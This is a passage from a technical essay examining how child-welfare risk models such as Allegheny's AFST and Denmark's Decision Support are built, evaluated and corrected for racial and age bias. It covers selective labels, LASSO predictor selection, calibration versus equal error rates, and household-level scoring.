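4. Average these values over the referrals of interest, such as all those that the model under test flags.

Suppose 100 similar referrals each have a 75% chance of investigation, and the first model estimates their risk at 30% when it is really 40%. The method assigns 0.3 to each of the 75 referrals the agency investigates. Of the 25 the agency closes, 10 lead to a new referral and get 0.3 + 0.7/0.25 = 3.1, and the other 15 get 0.3 − 0.3/0.25 = −0.9. The last two values are not valid probabilities for individual children, but the average over all 100 referrals is 0.40, the correct risk. Dividing by 0.25 gives the closed referrals more weight because they also represent the similar ones the agency investigated. The method gives the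 right average if either of its two models is right, provided the three assumptions hold.

The data covered more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 variables for each. Coston and colleagues fitted a conventional model to all calls and a counterfactual model to closed calls, using random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. Which model did better depended on the test. The conventional model did better when judged against the recorded outcomes of all calls, and the two did about equally well on closed calls alone. The counterfactual model ranked calls better on the doubly robust test and was well calibrated, while the conventional model underestimated risk.

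Conclusions about race changed as well. When tested against recorded outcomes, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race. It appeared to overstate the risk for Black families because the county had investigated them more often, and new referrals were less common after an investigation. In the doubly robust test, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the conventional model underestimated the risk for both.

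This test relies on the same assumptions as the counterfactual model, so it could favor that model even if those assumptions were false. Coston and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with caseworkers' later decisions. If each model flagged half of all calls, roughly the county's investigation rate, the conventional model would identify about half of the children who later went into foster care, no better than flagging calls at random, while the counterfactual model would identify 73%. Among investigated children, the conventional model had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting later removal, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

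These results are good evidence against fitting a model to all calls with new referrals as the outcome, but weaker evidence that investigations make children safer. Some of the drop in new referrals may reflect children's absence from home. A child in foster care is unlikely to be the subject of a new report about the home, and the average stay in Michigan is 17 months, according to Baron and colleagues. The AUC of 0.62 is also well below the 0.76 that Version 2 of the AFST achieved by predicting removal directly, although caseworkers' decisions are an imperfect standard for either model.

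### When equal error rates hide unequal ones

A model can predict counterfactual risk perfectly and still look unfair on recorded outcomes. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 children, 40 of whom would have a new referral if the agency did nothing, and a perfect model flags exactly those children. The agency helps 10 of the flagged children in group A and 30 in group B, and the help always works. The records then show no new referral for 70 children in group A, including 10 whom the model flagged, and for 90 in group B, including 30 whom it flagged. The false positive rate therefore appears to be 14% in group A and 33% in group B, although the true rate is zero in both.

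Coston and colleagues proved that equality on recorded outcomes implies equality on counterfactual outcomes only under a strict balance condition. When comparing how common the outcome is in each group, the condition holds if the agency acts equally often for both groups, overall and among equally endangered children, and gets the same results in both. Child welfare agencies are unlikely to meet these requirements.

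Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in two groups with equal underlying risk. The simulated agency intervened in 71% of cases in one group and 40% in the other, and each intervention cut the risk by 90%. Among children who would have had the bad outcome without intervention, the model's average risk score was 0.50 in both groups. They then applied a standard correction that equalizes error rates on recorded outcomes. The average fell to 0.42 in the group that the agency had helped more often and 0.36 in the other. The correction thus made the model more likely to overlook endangered children in the group that had received less help.

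This experiment was not repeated on the Allegheny data, where the recorded outcomes and error rates were already balanced by race. It remains unclear how much harm such a correction would do in a real county.

### Putting limits on what screeners know

If screeners know things that the records omit, developers can still calculate a range for the true risk. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from an identity:

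true rate = m + c·δ

Here m is the outcome rate among investigated referrals with the same records, c is the share of all referrals with those records that screeners closed, and δ is the outcome rate that closed referrals would have had, minus m. In the first group of the warning-sign example, m is 17.5%, c is 0.6 and δ is 5% − 17.5% = −12.5 points, which gives the correct 10%. In practice δ is unknown, so the analyst has to assume limits for it.

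| Assumed removal rate if the agency had investigated the closed referrals | Range for the first group | Range for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 7% to 67% | 8% to 48% |
| Between a quarter of the investigated rate and all of it | 9.6% to 17.5% | 9.3% to 13.3% |
| Between half of the investigated rate and all of it | 12.3% to 17.5% | 10.7% to 13.3% |

With no assumption, the ranges are too wide to guide a decision. The ranges in the second row contain the true 10% for both groups, and because they overlap, an auditor could not justify calling the first group riskier. Both ranges in the third row are wrong, though they look more useful, because screeners were better at spotting danger than the analyst assumed.

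Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at an Australian bank, not to child welfare. A conventional analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences between approved and rejected applicants would have to be for this gap to disappear. A child welfare auditor could report the same kind of figure for a racial gap, and readers could judge whether screeners plausibly know enough beyond the recorded data to produce differences that large.

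Another record that exists for everyone, which in child welfare could be hospital injuries, can narrow the range. The method assumes that this record matches the missing outcome as often among closed referrals as among investigated ones. This assumption could fail if investigators send children for medical examinations, because doctors would then find more of the injuries in investigated families. More recent work has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, also obtains only ranges when decision makers have information that the algorithm lacks.

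### Comparing lenient and strict screeners

Strict screeners can supply some of the missing outcomes. If a hotline assigns calls at random, a strict screener investigates many referrals that a lenient colleague would close. In the warning-sign example, a screener who investigated 900 of the 1,000 referrals would see removal in 95 of them, or 10.6%, close to the true rate.

In Michigan, Baron and colleagues applied this idea to a different missing outcome, whether removed children would have been maltreated at home. They measured maltreatment by a new investigation within six months. The state's hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest. The team extrapolated from screeners with very low removal rates to a hypothetical "supremely negligent" screener whose calls never led to removal. The estimated risk of a new investigation was 12.9% for Black children and 14.1%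 for white children.

The estimates required little extrapolation, because only 2% of Michigan calls ended in removal. The risk of a new investigation at home is between 12.5% and 15.1% for Black children and between 13.7% and 15.4% for white children. The lower limits assume that none of the removed children would have had a new investigation at home, and the upper limits assume that all of them would have. Nationally, 6.2% of investigated children go into foster care, and Baron and colleagues used similar limits for the national analysis, without random assignment. For the lower limit, they assumed instead that removed children would have fared like those left at home.

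The gap is much larger for a model that predicts removal after an investigation, since Allegheny's screeners closed 52% of GPS referrals. Extrapolating that far can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose that the two rows of totals in the warning-sign example came from two screeners who investigated 40% and 60% of the same mix of calls. A straight line through their removal rates after investigation, 17.5% and 13.3%, gives 5% when every call is investigated, half the true figure. A line through their removals per 1,000 calls, 70 and 80, gives the correct figure of 100. An analyst who had only the two screeners' results could not tell which line to use.

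The Michigan method also assumes that a screener affects later maltreatment only through removal. This assumption would be wrong if an investigation frightened a parent into changing or led to useful services. Baron and colleagues argue that services have little effect in Michigan because few families accept them; for one common parenting program, 5% to 10% do. Their findings also held up when they relaxed the assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision makers to train a model, but describes the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong.

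An agency could fill the gap in outcome data directly by investigating a small random sample of the referrals it would otherwise close. But this would burden families whom screeners had seen no reason to investigate.

### Learning from screeners who agree

None of these methods helps much if screeners always close a certain kind of referral, because there are no investigated cases for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes treating screeners' agreement as information about the missing outcome. If every screener closes such referrals, the developer assumes they are low-risk and enters a 0 for the missing outcome.

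Only one screener handles each call, so agreement between screeners can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, inferred it by training a model to predict screeners' decisions. They then estimated how much each screener's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model was nearly certain and its prediction depended on the decisions of many screeners, they assumed screeners would agree on the case and used the predicted decision as the label. For all other cases, they kept the recorded outcome.

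In child maltreatment hotline data, screeners consistently treated some cases as high-risk, but models trained to predict removal did not fully capture them. The new method significantly improved precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, for these cases. This could help families who need a visit and services but are unlikely to lose their children. However, part of the improvement comes from the method's design, because it counts the screeners' shared judgment as correct.

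Screeners may also agree because they share a prejudice. If they all investigate a certain kind of poor family, a model trained with this method will learn to flag such families too, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the model flags groups at different rates, but a difference could reflect how much danger children in each group actually face, and a biased model could still flag groups at equal rates.

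The method also would not solve the warning-sign example. The 1,000 referrals look identical in the records, so a model of screeners' decisions would give each a 40% chance of investigation, and the method would have no agreement among screeners to learn from. The county would do better to add a field for the warning sign, although the entry would depend on the screener's judgment.

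## Choosing, fitting and correcting the model

Two teams using the same referrals, predictors and outcome label could build models that flag different families, because each team has to choose a type of model, decide which predictors to keep, fill gaps in the records and pick a measure of success. Developers usually make these choices by checking overall accuracy, which barely changes when a model gets worse for a small group.

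### Regression, trees and neural networks

Logistic and probit regression give each predictor one weight and add up the results. A decision tree splits the cases by one predictor after another, so the same fact can count differently in different families. A random forest averages many trees, while XGBoost adds trees in sequence to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks combine the predictors through several layers of weights, so a fact's effect can also differ between families.

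The choice of model matters when a predictor raises the risk of removal more for some children than for others. In a hypothetical county, half the children are infants and half are teenagers, and half the parents in each group are addicted to drugs. The agency removes 40% of the infants with an addicted parent and 10% of all other children. A linear regression with one weight for infancy and one for addiction predicts 32.5% for the infants with an addicted parent, which is too low, and 17.5% for the other infants, which is too high. A tree that splits on both predictors predicts all the rates correctly. A regression can too, but only if the developer thinks to add a column for infants with an addicted parent.

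For Version 2 of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared four methods on the same test data.

| Method | AUC | Referrals flagged as high risk | Flagged referrals with a removal | Share of all referrals with a removal that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.640 | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
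| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

For the third column of numbers, the developers' text gives a lower LASSO figure, about 43%. The figures above are probably right, because all four rows imply the same overall removal rate of 21%.

LASSO is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so the poor result in the first row isn't evidence against regression in general. With 451 overlapping predictors, the version without a penalty probably fitted chance patterns in the training data. Adding the penalty raised the AUC by 0.12, while switching from LASSO to a random forest raised it by only 0.003. The developers chose LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to install and debug.

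The team had made a similar choice for Version 1. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the team tried seven alternatives to probit regression, including a simple neural network, and a tuned random forest did best. The team kept probit regression because it was harder to see why a random forest gave a family a high score. A boosted version of the probit model raised the AUC only from 0.765 to 0.773.

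The Version 1 model's advantage over a simple rule was much larger than the differences among the better statistical methods. If the county had flagged every referral involving someone with at least two referrals in the past year, it would have flagged 21% of referrals, and 15% of those would have led to removal within two years. When the model flagged the same number of referrals, 27% of them led to removal within two years.

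The methods differed more by race. With LASSO, removal was 3.1 times as common among flagged Black children as among unflagged ones, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. With XGBoost, the ratios were 2.5 and 3.3. The developers took the similar ratios as a sign that LASSO was well calibrated, but ratios cannot show this. If 30% of flagged children and 10% of unflagged children are removed in one group, and 45% and 15% in another, both ratios are 3, although flagged children in the second group are removed more often. The developers also noted that removal rates after a flag differed slightly, which suggested that scores for non-Black children were too high compared with those for Black children. Critics usually suspect the opposite bias, but this comparison takes past removals as the standard.

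### Are the most severe cases outliers?

Saxena and colleagues argue that regression is a poor choice for child welfare because the worst abuse cases are statistical outliers. Analysts often delete outliers to improve a regression's fit, and a model designed to predict average outcomes tends to do badly on extreme ones.

Most of the disputed models predict whether something happened, so their outcome data contain no extreme values for an analyst to delete. A child whom the agency removed after a near-fatal beating and a child who spent two weeks in care are both recorded as 1. The worry about deleting outliers is reasonable for a model that predicts a quantity, such as an injury score from 0 to 100. A few scores of 95 can distort the weights of such a model, but an analyst who deletes them discards the severe cases that matter most.

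In logistic regression, removals that the model rated unlikely strongly influence its weights, because the fitting procedure maximizes the log-likelihood. If the model gives a child a 1% probability of removal, the log-likelihood falls by 4.6 when the agency removes the child, but by only 0.01 when the child stays at home.

If 950 removals in the training data followed neglect and 50 followed violence, a regression model's weights will mostly reflect what predicts neglect, but trees trained on the same label have this problem too. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked how each method's scores related to later deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. Each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with 0.074 more such cases per 1,000 for LASSO, 0.070 for the random forest, 0.061 for plain logistic regression and 0.059 for XGBoost. These events are so rare that the margins of error overlap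 widely, but the results give no reason to think trees would protect the most endangered children better.

### How LASSO chooses predictors

LASSO chooses the weights β that maximize

ℓ(β) − λ · Σ|βⱼ|

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which measures how well the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes. The sum adds up the absolute values of all the weights except the constant. The developer sets λ, the penalty per unit of weight. If a predictor doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, its weight is exactly zero and it drops out of the model.

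The price is harder to cover for rare records. Suppose developers first put all predictors on the same scale, as they usually do. Let h be the share of children with a particular record, and d the gap between those children's actual removal rate and the rate the model predicts without using the record. The record enters the model only if

d · √(h / (1 − h)) > λ

With λ at 0.02, a record that half of children have needs a gap of just over 2 percentage points to stay in the model, while one that 1% of children have needs a gap of about 20 points. The model could therefore drop an informative warning sign found mainly in a small immigrant community, and become less accurate for that community with almost no effect on the overall AUC.

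A few families can determine which of two similar records LASSO selects. In the invented data below, 1,000 families have up to two kinds of record, and the samples come from two different years.

| Records on file | Families | Removals, first sample | Removals, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail and probation | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Jail only | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Probation only | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 880 | 88 | 88 |

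In the first sample, the removal rate is 30% with a jail record and 10% without one, whether or not the family has a probation record, so LASSO drops probation. In the second sample, the pattern is reversed, so LASSO drops jail. Which record the model keeps therefore depends on a few families.

The AFST's developers set λ by cross-validation. They divided the training data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it on the other nine. According to the ACLU, they then applied the one-standard-error rule, which picks the largest λ whose AUC is within one standard error of the best. Suppose that λ values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 give AUCs of 0.760, 0.759, 0.757 and 0.751, with a standard error of 0.004. The rule picks 0.004, the largest λ with an AUC above the cutoff of 0.756.

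The rule accepts slightly lower measured accuracy in exchange for a simpler model. By the standard the developers used to set the penalty, they could also have left out the juvenile probation records. Removing those records lowered the AUC by 0.002 when the auditors refitted the model, while the published margin of error for Version 2 implies a standard error of about 0.006 on the test data. However, comparing two models on the same children can detect differences smaller than that standard error.

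### Arbitrary cutoffs and equally accurate models

The developers of Version 1 chose predictors by their t-ratios. A t-ratio is a weight divided by its standard error, so a large one means chance is unlikely to explain the weight. The developers added predictors in blocks and dropped those with a t-ratio below 1.6. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples, each with 30% of the rows, and kept the predictors with t-ratios above 2.2. This reduced more than 800 candidate predictors to 112, of which 71 had a weight in the removal model. In footnotes, the developers called the first cutoff "rather arbitrary" and said they had chosen the second by trial and error.

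This method is also less likely to keep a predictor based on a rare record. For example, a weight of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 has a t-ratio of 3. If the record were a tenth as common, the standard error would be about three times as large, and the same weight would fail both tests. The ACLU points out that the cutoffs could have determined whether a family's psychiatric diagnoses or benefits history affected its chance of an investigation.

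Every selection method needs a cutoff, and the one-standard-error rule is also a convention. An arbitrary cutoff is harmless if nearby values give families the same scores, but otherwise choosing it is a policy decision. A single AUC cannot show whether the scores would change.

The jail and probation example shows why. The model from the first sample flags 110 families with a jail record, and the model from the second flags 110 with a probation record. If the county tested both on the two samples combined, each model's flags would include 64 removals, and their AUCs would be identical. But only 100 families are flagged by both models, and each model flags ten that the other doesn't. If police in this county often jail Black parents for minor offenses, the ten families with only a jail record may be mostly Black. The first model would then flag more Black families than the second with no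 gain in accuracy.

Researchers call this model multiplicity. It also occurred in Allegheny County, where Vaithianathan and colleagues noted that their four models gave scores above 17 to different families. Black children made up between 35.2% and 36.8% of those flagged by the three best models, so the choice among these methods had little effect on the racial mix, but it could still have decided what happened to an individual family. A county could measure this by refitting its model on many random samples and counting the families that cross the threshold in some versions but not in others.

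### Missing records, rare outcomes and old data

For Version 2, the developers entered a zero when the data for a predictor were missing. A zero for past referrals could therefore mean either that the family had none or that the data were missing. In many categories, the developers added another column to mark missing data, so that the model could weight it separately. The column marking that the father's education was missing from the birth record kept a nonzero weight. This information is probably missing most often when no father is named, so the column may partly stand in for single motherhood.

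Some records are missing because Pennsylvania law requires the county to delete reports of abuse or severe neglect within time limits that range from one year and 120 days for unfounded reports to more than five years for founded ones. By the time the developers got the data, many of the older reports were gone. A family referred in 2010 could therefore appear to have a shorter history than the screener had seen.

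Developers also have to decide how to treat rare outcomes, and one method is to give extra weight to the children who have the outcome. The Allegheny team counted each removal 4.43 times in its XGBoost model to balance the larger number of children who stayed at home. This multiplies the predicted odds by about 4.43, so a child with a true probability of 10% gets a predicted probability of about 33%. The order of the children may not change much, and a score based only on ranks may be unaffected. But a developer who reports the probabilities has to correct them for the weighting first.

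Old training data can also distort the ranks. In the live scores from 2021 that the ACLU examined, a 20 meant that a child's predicted probability would have ranked in the top 5% of referrals from 2010 to 2014. If callers had become quicker to report families since then, more than 5% of children could receive a 20. The effect would be largest in neighborhoods where reporting had increased the most, even if children there were no less safe.

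### Keeping the test data separate

A test is valid only if the test cases had no part in building the model. Allegheny County's first published test was unreliable because siblings appeared in both the training and test data. After correcting for this, the Department of Human Services put the AUC of Version 1's removal model at 0.70.

Another flaw in the original procedure was that the developers selected their predictors using all 76,964 rows before setting aside 30% of the rows to test the weights. The test rows had therefore already influenced the choice of predictors. For Version 2, the team kept all children from the same referral together in either the training set or the test set.

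A random split tests the model on referrals from the same years it was trained on. A county that wants to know how a model will perform next year should train it on earlier referrals and test it on later ones.

### The audit of a Danish decision support tool

*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) contains the most detailed criticism of a model's construction. It audits Decision Support, a Danish tool that researchers tried out on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. The auditors got the model's weights and some documentation through a freedom of information request, but the developers declined to share their code or test results.

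The developers used about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. They set a child's outcome label to 1 if, within 180 days, the child went into care, the authorities received a severe new referral, or the municipality started a preventive measure. Preventive measures can include practical help for the family or a place in a youth club, but the documentation is unclear about which ones counted. The developers tried a decision tree, a random forest and a version of LASSO. All three performed about equally well, and the developers chose LASSO because it was the most transparent. It reduced roughly 300 predictors to nine.

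The final model is a linear regression, so anyone can recalculate its scores. Each year of age adds 0.0112 to the raw result, and a referral for a parent's substance abuse adds 0.102, about as much as nine years of age. The software then converts the result to a score from 1 to 10, with each score covering a tenth of the predictions.

The auditors compared invented children, assuming that the current referral also counted in each child's referral history. The first column of scores below uses that assumption, and the second leaves the current referral out.

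| Child with no earlier record | Current referral counted in history | Current referral not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn, parent's substance abuse | 6 | 4 |
| 12-year-old, skipping school | 7 | 5 |
| 17-year-old, skipping school | 9 | 8 |

A case from the trial suggests that the second column is closer to how the tool worked. The tool gave a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect a score of 1, while the social worker gave the child a 9. Under the formula, a two-year-old can score 1 only if the history contains no referrals. If the tool did work as the second column shows, a truant teenager would score twice as high as a newborn whose parents abuse drugs.

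Hansen and colleagues call this age discrimination. Teenagers are more likely to have the recorded outcomes, since Danish authorities receive more referrals about older children and place more of them in care, and a defender of the model could point to this. But the difference is partly due to what the label counts. Severe referrals include those for crimes committed by the child, which a newborn cannot commit, and babies cannot tell a teacher that someone is hurting them, as older children can.

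The type of model may add to the problem. With a single weight for age, predictions can only rise or fall steadily as children get older, so a model that scores teenagers high has to score newborns low. The AFST avoids this by using separate columns for age groups, such as children under one. But separate columns might not have changed the Danish scores much, because placements rise almost steadily with age in the public figures the auditors cite. Hansen and colleagues suggest instead expanding the training data to include children who have never been referred. That probably would not help, because such children are more common at younger ages and would all have a 0 in the outcome column.

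The audit's evidence of data leakage is weaker. The developers put the predictors on a common scale before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the averages they used came partly from the test cases. The auditors cite research in which similar mistakes inflated the AUC by as much as 0.35. But this step did not use the outcomes, and with 120,000 referrals the averages would have been nearly the same without the test cases. A bigger danger is that the same child can appear in several referrals. If the developers split the data by referral rather than by child, some children were in both the training and test sets.

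Hansen and colleagues also object that severe referrals appear both as predictors and in the outcome label. This would be a serious leak if the current referral counted toward the outcome, because every child referred for abuse would then be labelled 1. It probably did not count, because the model's weight for a physical or sexual abuse referral raises the prediction by only about 15 percentage points. The model more likely uses one severe referral to predict another. That can still create a feedback loop if people report some families more readily than others.

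The audit also treats a small negative weight on placements in the past year as a sign that the model is inconsistent. However, such a placement raises the score overall, because it also counts among placements in the past five years, which have a larger positive weight.

Age remains the strongest objection to the tool and is enough to make it unsuitable for deciding which young children need help. Its data were also out of date by the time of the trial. Referrals in Denmark rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019. One extra recent referral raises a child's result by 0.044, which is enough to move many children up by two points.

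The developers have since built a version with XGBoost and reported an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for a version from before the trial. Work paused because of doubts about whether testing the new version on real cases would be legal. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection and found that none was fully implemented.

### Which measure of accuracy to use

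The Allegheny team trained its LASSO model to maximize AUC, which gives equal weight to every pair of children the model ranks. But the county's strongest recommendation applies only above a score of 17. A model's AUC can rise because it ranks low-risk children better, even if its ranking doesn't improve which children get flagged. AUC also gives more weight to the larger group when a model does better for one group and worse for another.

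AUC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a pair of children, one with the outcome and one without it, however rare the outcome is. Hansen and colleagues are mistaken in arguing that this reading holds only if the outcome is about as common as its absence. They are right that a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, as the South American model did. The constant in the Danish model, which in this kind of regression equals the average outcome, suggests that about 12% of the cases had the outcome, while Hansen and colleagues estimate about 70% from public statistics.

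What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research center, used a different measure and reached a much less favorable conclusion. It built models with four local authorities and decided in advance that a successful model needed an average precision of 0.65. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more of the children with the outcome. In 2020 the center reported that none of its models had reached this standard. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong.

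Setting the standard in advance was good practice because it kept the researchers from choosing a measure afterwards that made their models look better. But an average precision of 0.65 is hard to reach when the outcome is rare, because a model that ranks children at random has an average precision equal to the outcome's prevalence, whereas its AUC is always 0.5. The AFST would almost certainly fail the English test too, since only about 55% of referrals with a score of 20 led to a removal in Version 2's test data. The English results are a good reason not to treat a flag as a finding about a family, but they don't show that English data are less informative than Allegheny's.

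The center has since become part of Foundations, another research body. Some English councils had already built or bought predictive systems. One supplier, Xantura, argued that releasing details could harm its commercial interests. Without such details, it is hard for outsiders to run a similar test.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A developer may try to correct a racial gap in a model's error rates. But if the recorded outcome is more common in one group, no imperfect model can be calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates in both.

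Let q be the share of a group that has the recorded outcome. Let M₁ be the average predicted probability among children with the outcome, and M₀ the average among those without it. If the model is calibrated, the group's overall average prediction must equal q:

q·M₁ + (1 − q)·M₀ = q

Solving for q gives

q = M₀ / (1 − M₁ + M₀)

Errors are equal in this sense when M₁ and M₀ are each the same in both groups. The right side of the equation depends only on these two values, so q must also be the same in both groups. The only exception is a perfect model, with M₁ = 1 and M₀ = 0, for which the fraction is undefined and q can take any value.

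In the opening section's example of a calibrated model, 25% of children in group A and 13% in group B were removed. In group A, the average prediction was 34% for children who were later removed and 22% for the others. If group B had the same two averages, its overall average prediction would be 0.13 × 34% + 0.87 × 22%, or about 23.6%, nearly twice its actual removal rate of 13%.

The same conflict affects flags. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of flags that are correct, here called v, gives the false positive rate r in terms of v, q and the sensitivity t:

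r = t · q/(1 − q) · (1 − v)/v

If the true positive rate and the positive predictive value are both 50% in two groups, the false positive rate is 16.7% in a group where 25% of children have the outcome and 7.5% in a group where 13% do. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer has to let at least one of the other two measures differ between the groups.

### Corrections in Oregon and New Zealand

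Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis group corrections by timing. Developers can change the training data before fitting the model, add a fairness requirement during fitting, or adjust the scores afterwards.

Oregon built a correction into the Safety at Screening Tool, the hotline model it introduced in 2018. The model used only the state's own child welfare records (Oregon DHS, 2019) and gave each child two scores from 1 to 4, one for the chance of a future investigation and one for the chance of removal. According to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, the correction was meant to reduce racial and ethnic disproportionality in whom the tool misidentified, so it targeted errors, not just each group's average score.

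Such corrections often use different thresholds for different groups. In the opening section's example, flagging everyone with a 40% probability gave false positive rates of 40% in group A and 7% in group B. Suppose the agency instead flags a random half of group A's children at 40%, and all of group B's children at 40% plus one in seven of those at 10%. The false positive rate is then about 20% in both groups, and the agency flags about 40% of removals in each.

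To achieve this equality, the agency leaves 250 children with a 40% probability unflagged in group A and flags about 129 children with a 10% probability in group B. A flag is followed by removal 40% of the time in group A and 23% in group B. A county might accept this if it had good reason to think group A's removals were inflated, but it would be hard to justify if the removals reflected real danger.

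Oregon announced in 2022 that it would drop the tool. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reported that officials had tried to address racial bias in its design. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022), agency spokesman Jake Sunderland said the correction responded to "the biases in the data" and denied that recent media coverage had prompted the withdrawal. An agency can abandon a tool for many reasons, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the correction failed to equalize errors.

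In New Zealand, Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis favor working on the problem while fitting the model. They worry that changing the training data would conflict with legal requirements for accurate data, and they want developers to have access to ethnicity so that they can check and correct the model. Their work is theoretical, but a constrained regression shows how the idea could operate. The developer chooses the weights that maximize ℓ(β), subject to a limit such as

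|average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B| ≤ c

When c is large, the limit has no effect. As c shrinks, the weights move away from the values that best fit the records. The developer can plot the loss of accuracy against the gap between the groups and let the agency choose a point on the curve. The limit could apply to false positive rates instead, although that is harder to compute.

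But the correction can leave much of the bias in place if the limit uses a biased label. In the earlier example, 10% of children in each group are maltreated, but the agency records a finding for 4.9% in group A and 8.7% in group B. Suppose a correction works perfectly, so the model flags 60% of children with a finding and 5% of those without one in both groups. Suppose also that among children with the same recorded label, the model flags maltreated and safe children at the same rate.

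| Per 1,000 children | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 77 | 98 |
| Maltreated children flagged, out of 100 | 27 | 38 |
| Safe children flagged, out of 900 | 50 | 60 |

The model flags a fifth more of group B's safe children than of group A's, and misses more of group A's maltreated children than of group B's. An audit against the records would show equal error rates for the two groups. To remove both gaps, the developer would have to aim for unequal error rates on the recorded label. Calculating the right rates would require knowing how often the agency misses maltreatment or records it falsely in each group.

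## From a child's probability to a family's score

Developers mostly test and correct a model one child at a time, but a call screener makes a single decision about a whole household. The AFST's software therefore converts each child's probability of removal into a score from 1 to 20, takes the highest score in the household, and applies the county's rules about scores and ages. These steps don't change the fitted model, but they help determine how many and which families the county treats as high risk.

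### What a score of 20 means

Each score is a band covering 5% of a reference sample, the developers' test data from 2010 to 2014. A score of 20 means only that a child's probability would have been in the top 5% of that sample. The bands hold equal numbers of children but cover unequal ranges of probability. Suppose band 20 starts at a probability of 40% and band 19 at 30%. A child at 41% and a child at 90% both get a 20, while a child at 39% gets a 19. Near the bottom, where many children have similar probabilities, the difference between 2% and 3% might change the score by several points.

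In Version 2's test data, about 45% of cases with a score of 20 did not end in removal, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain. Among all referrals above Version 1's threshold for a "mandatory" investigation, including those that staff had closed, only 22% led to a removal within two years.

The ACLU points out that some of the tool's developers helped write an earlier paper that called the use of 20 bands "not a principled decision". A screener could instead see a statement such as "about 40 in 100 children with similar records were removed". That would be harder to misread, but it would still describe removals rather than harm.

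Some families get no score. The software needs more than basic details, such as age and address, for at least one person on the referral. About 10% of referrals in April 2017 did not meet this requirement, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

### One score for the whole household

The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The five-year-old is the alleged victim in the referral. The software uses the highest score, 18, though it could show the screener all three scores or only the five-year-old's. Under the rules described by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the screener sees only the "High-Risk Protocol" label because at least one child is under 16.

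One child can have the high score while another meets the age requirement. If the oldest child were 17, the family would still get the label, because the other two are under 16. Such cases may be common. The county says many children in high-risk referrals are older and have long histories with child protection and other services.

The county has good reasons to score every child on a referral. Its staff must assess all of them, under a policy that predates the tool, and they consider it somewhat arbitrary which children are marked as victims. A caller may also report a child other than the one at greatest risk. If a teacher reports a ten-year-old for missing school, and the baby at home has a score of 19, a tool that scored only the ten-year-old would miss the main reason for concern.

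The ACLU replies that a duty to assess every child doesn't settle how to display the scores. That is right, and showing all three would be easy. A screener who saw 5, 10 and 18 would know that the teenager had the highest score, and could ask whether the teenager's history had anything to do with the call. But the screener would still need a rule for combining the scores, because the county makes a single decision about whether to investigate the household.

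The highest score is a sensible starting point for such a rule. The chance that the agency removes at least one child can't be lower than the chance for the child most at risk, and it is usually higher in a household with several children. However, the software compares the highest-scoring child with a reference sample of individual children, not with the highest-scoring children in other households. The scores are defined so that about 15% of children in the reference sample score 18 or more, but about 24% of referrals met Version 2's conditions for the High-Risk Protocol, even after the age rule had excluded some.

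### Why larger families score higher

Each additional child gives a household another chance of a high score. If 15% of children score 18 or more, and siblings' scores are unrelated, the chance that at least one of k children does so is

1 − 0.85^k

If siblings' scores were independent, a household with one child would have a 15% chance, and a household with five children would have a 56% chance. Real siblings' scores are correlated because siblings share their parents' jail, treatment and child welfare records, so the true effect of household size is smaller. If siblings always had identical scores, household size would have no effect. The middle column below assumes that the probabilities behind the scores, once rescaled, follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between siblings.

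| Children in the household | Unrelated scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 40% | 15% |

Large families are also less likely to meet the rule for low scores, because every child must score 12 or less and be at least seven years old. If 60% of children score 12 or less, a one-child household has a 60% chance of meeting the score condition alone. A five-child household has an 8% chance if the children's scores are independent.

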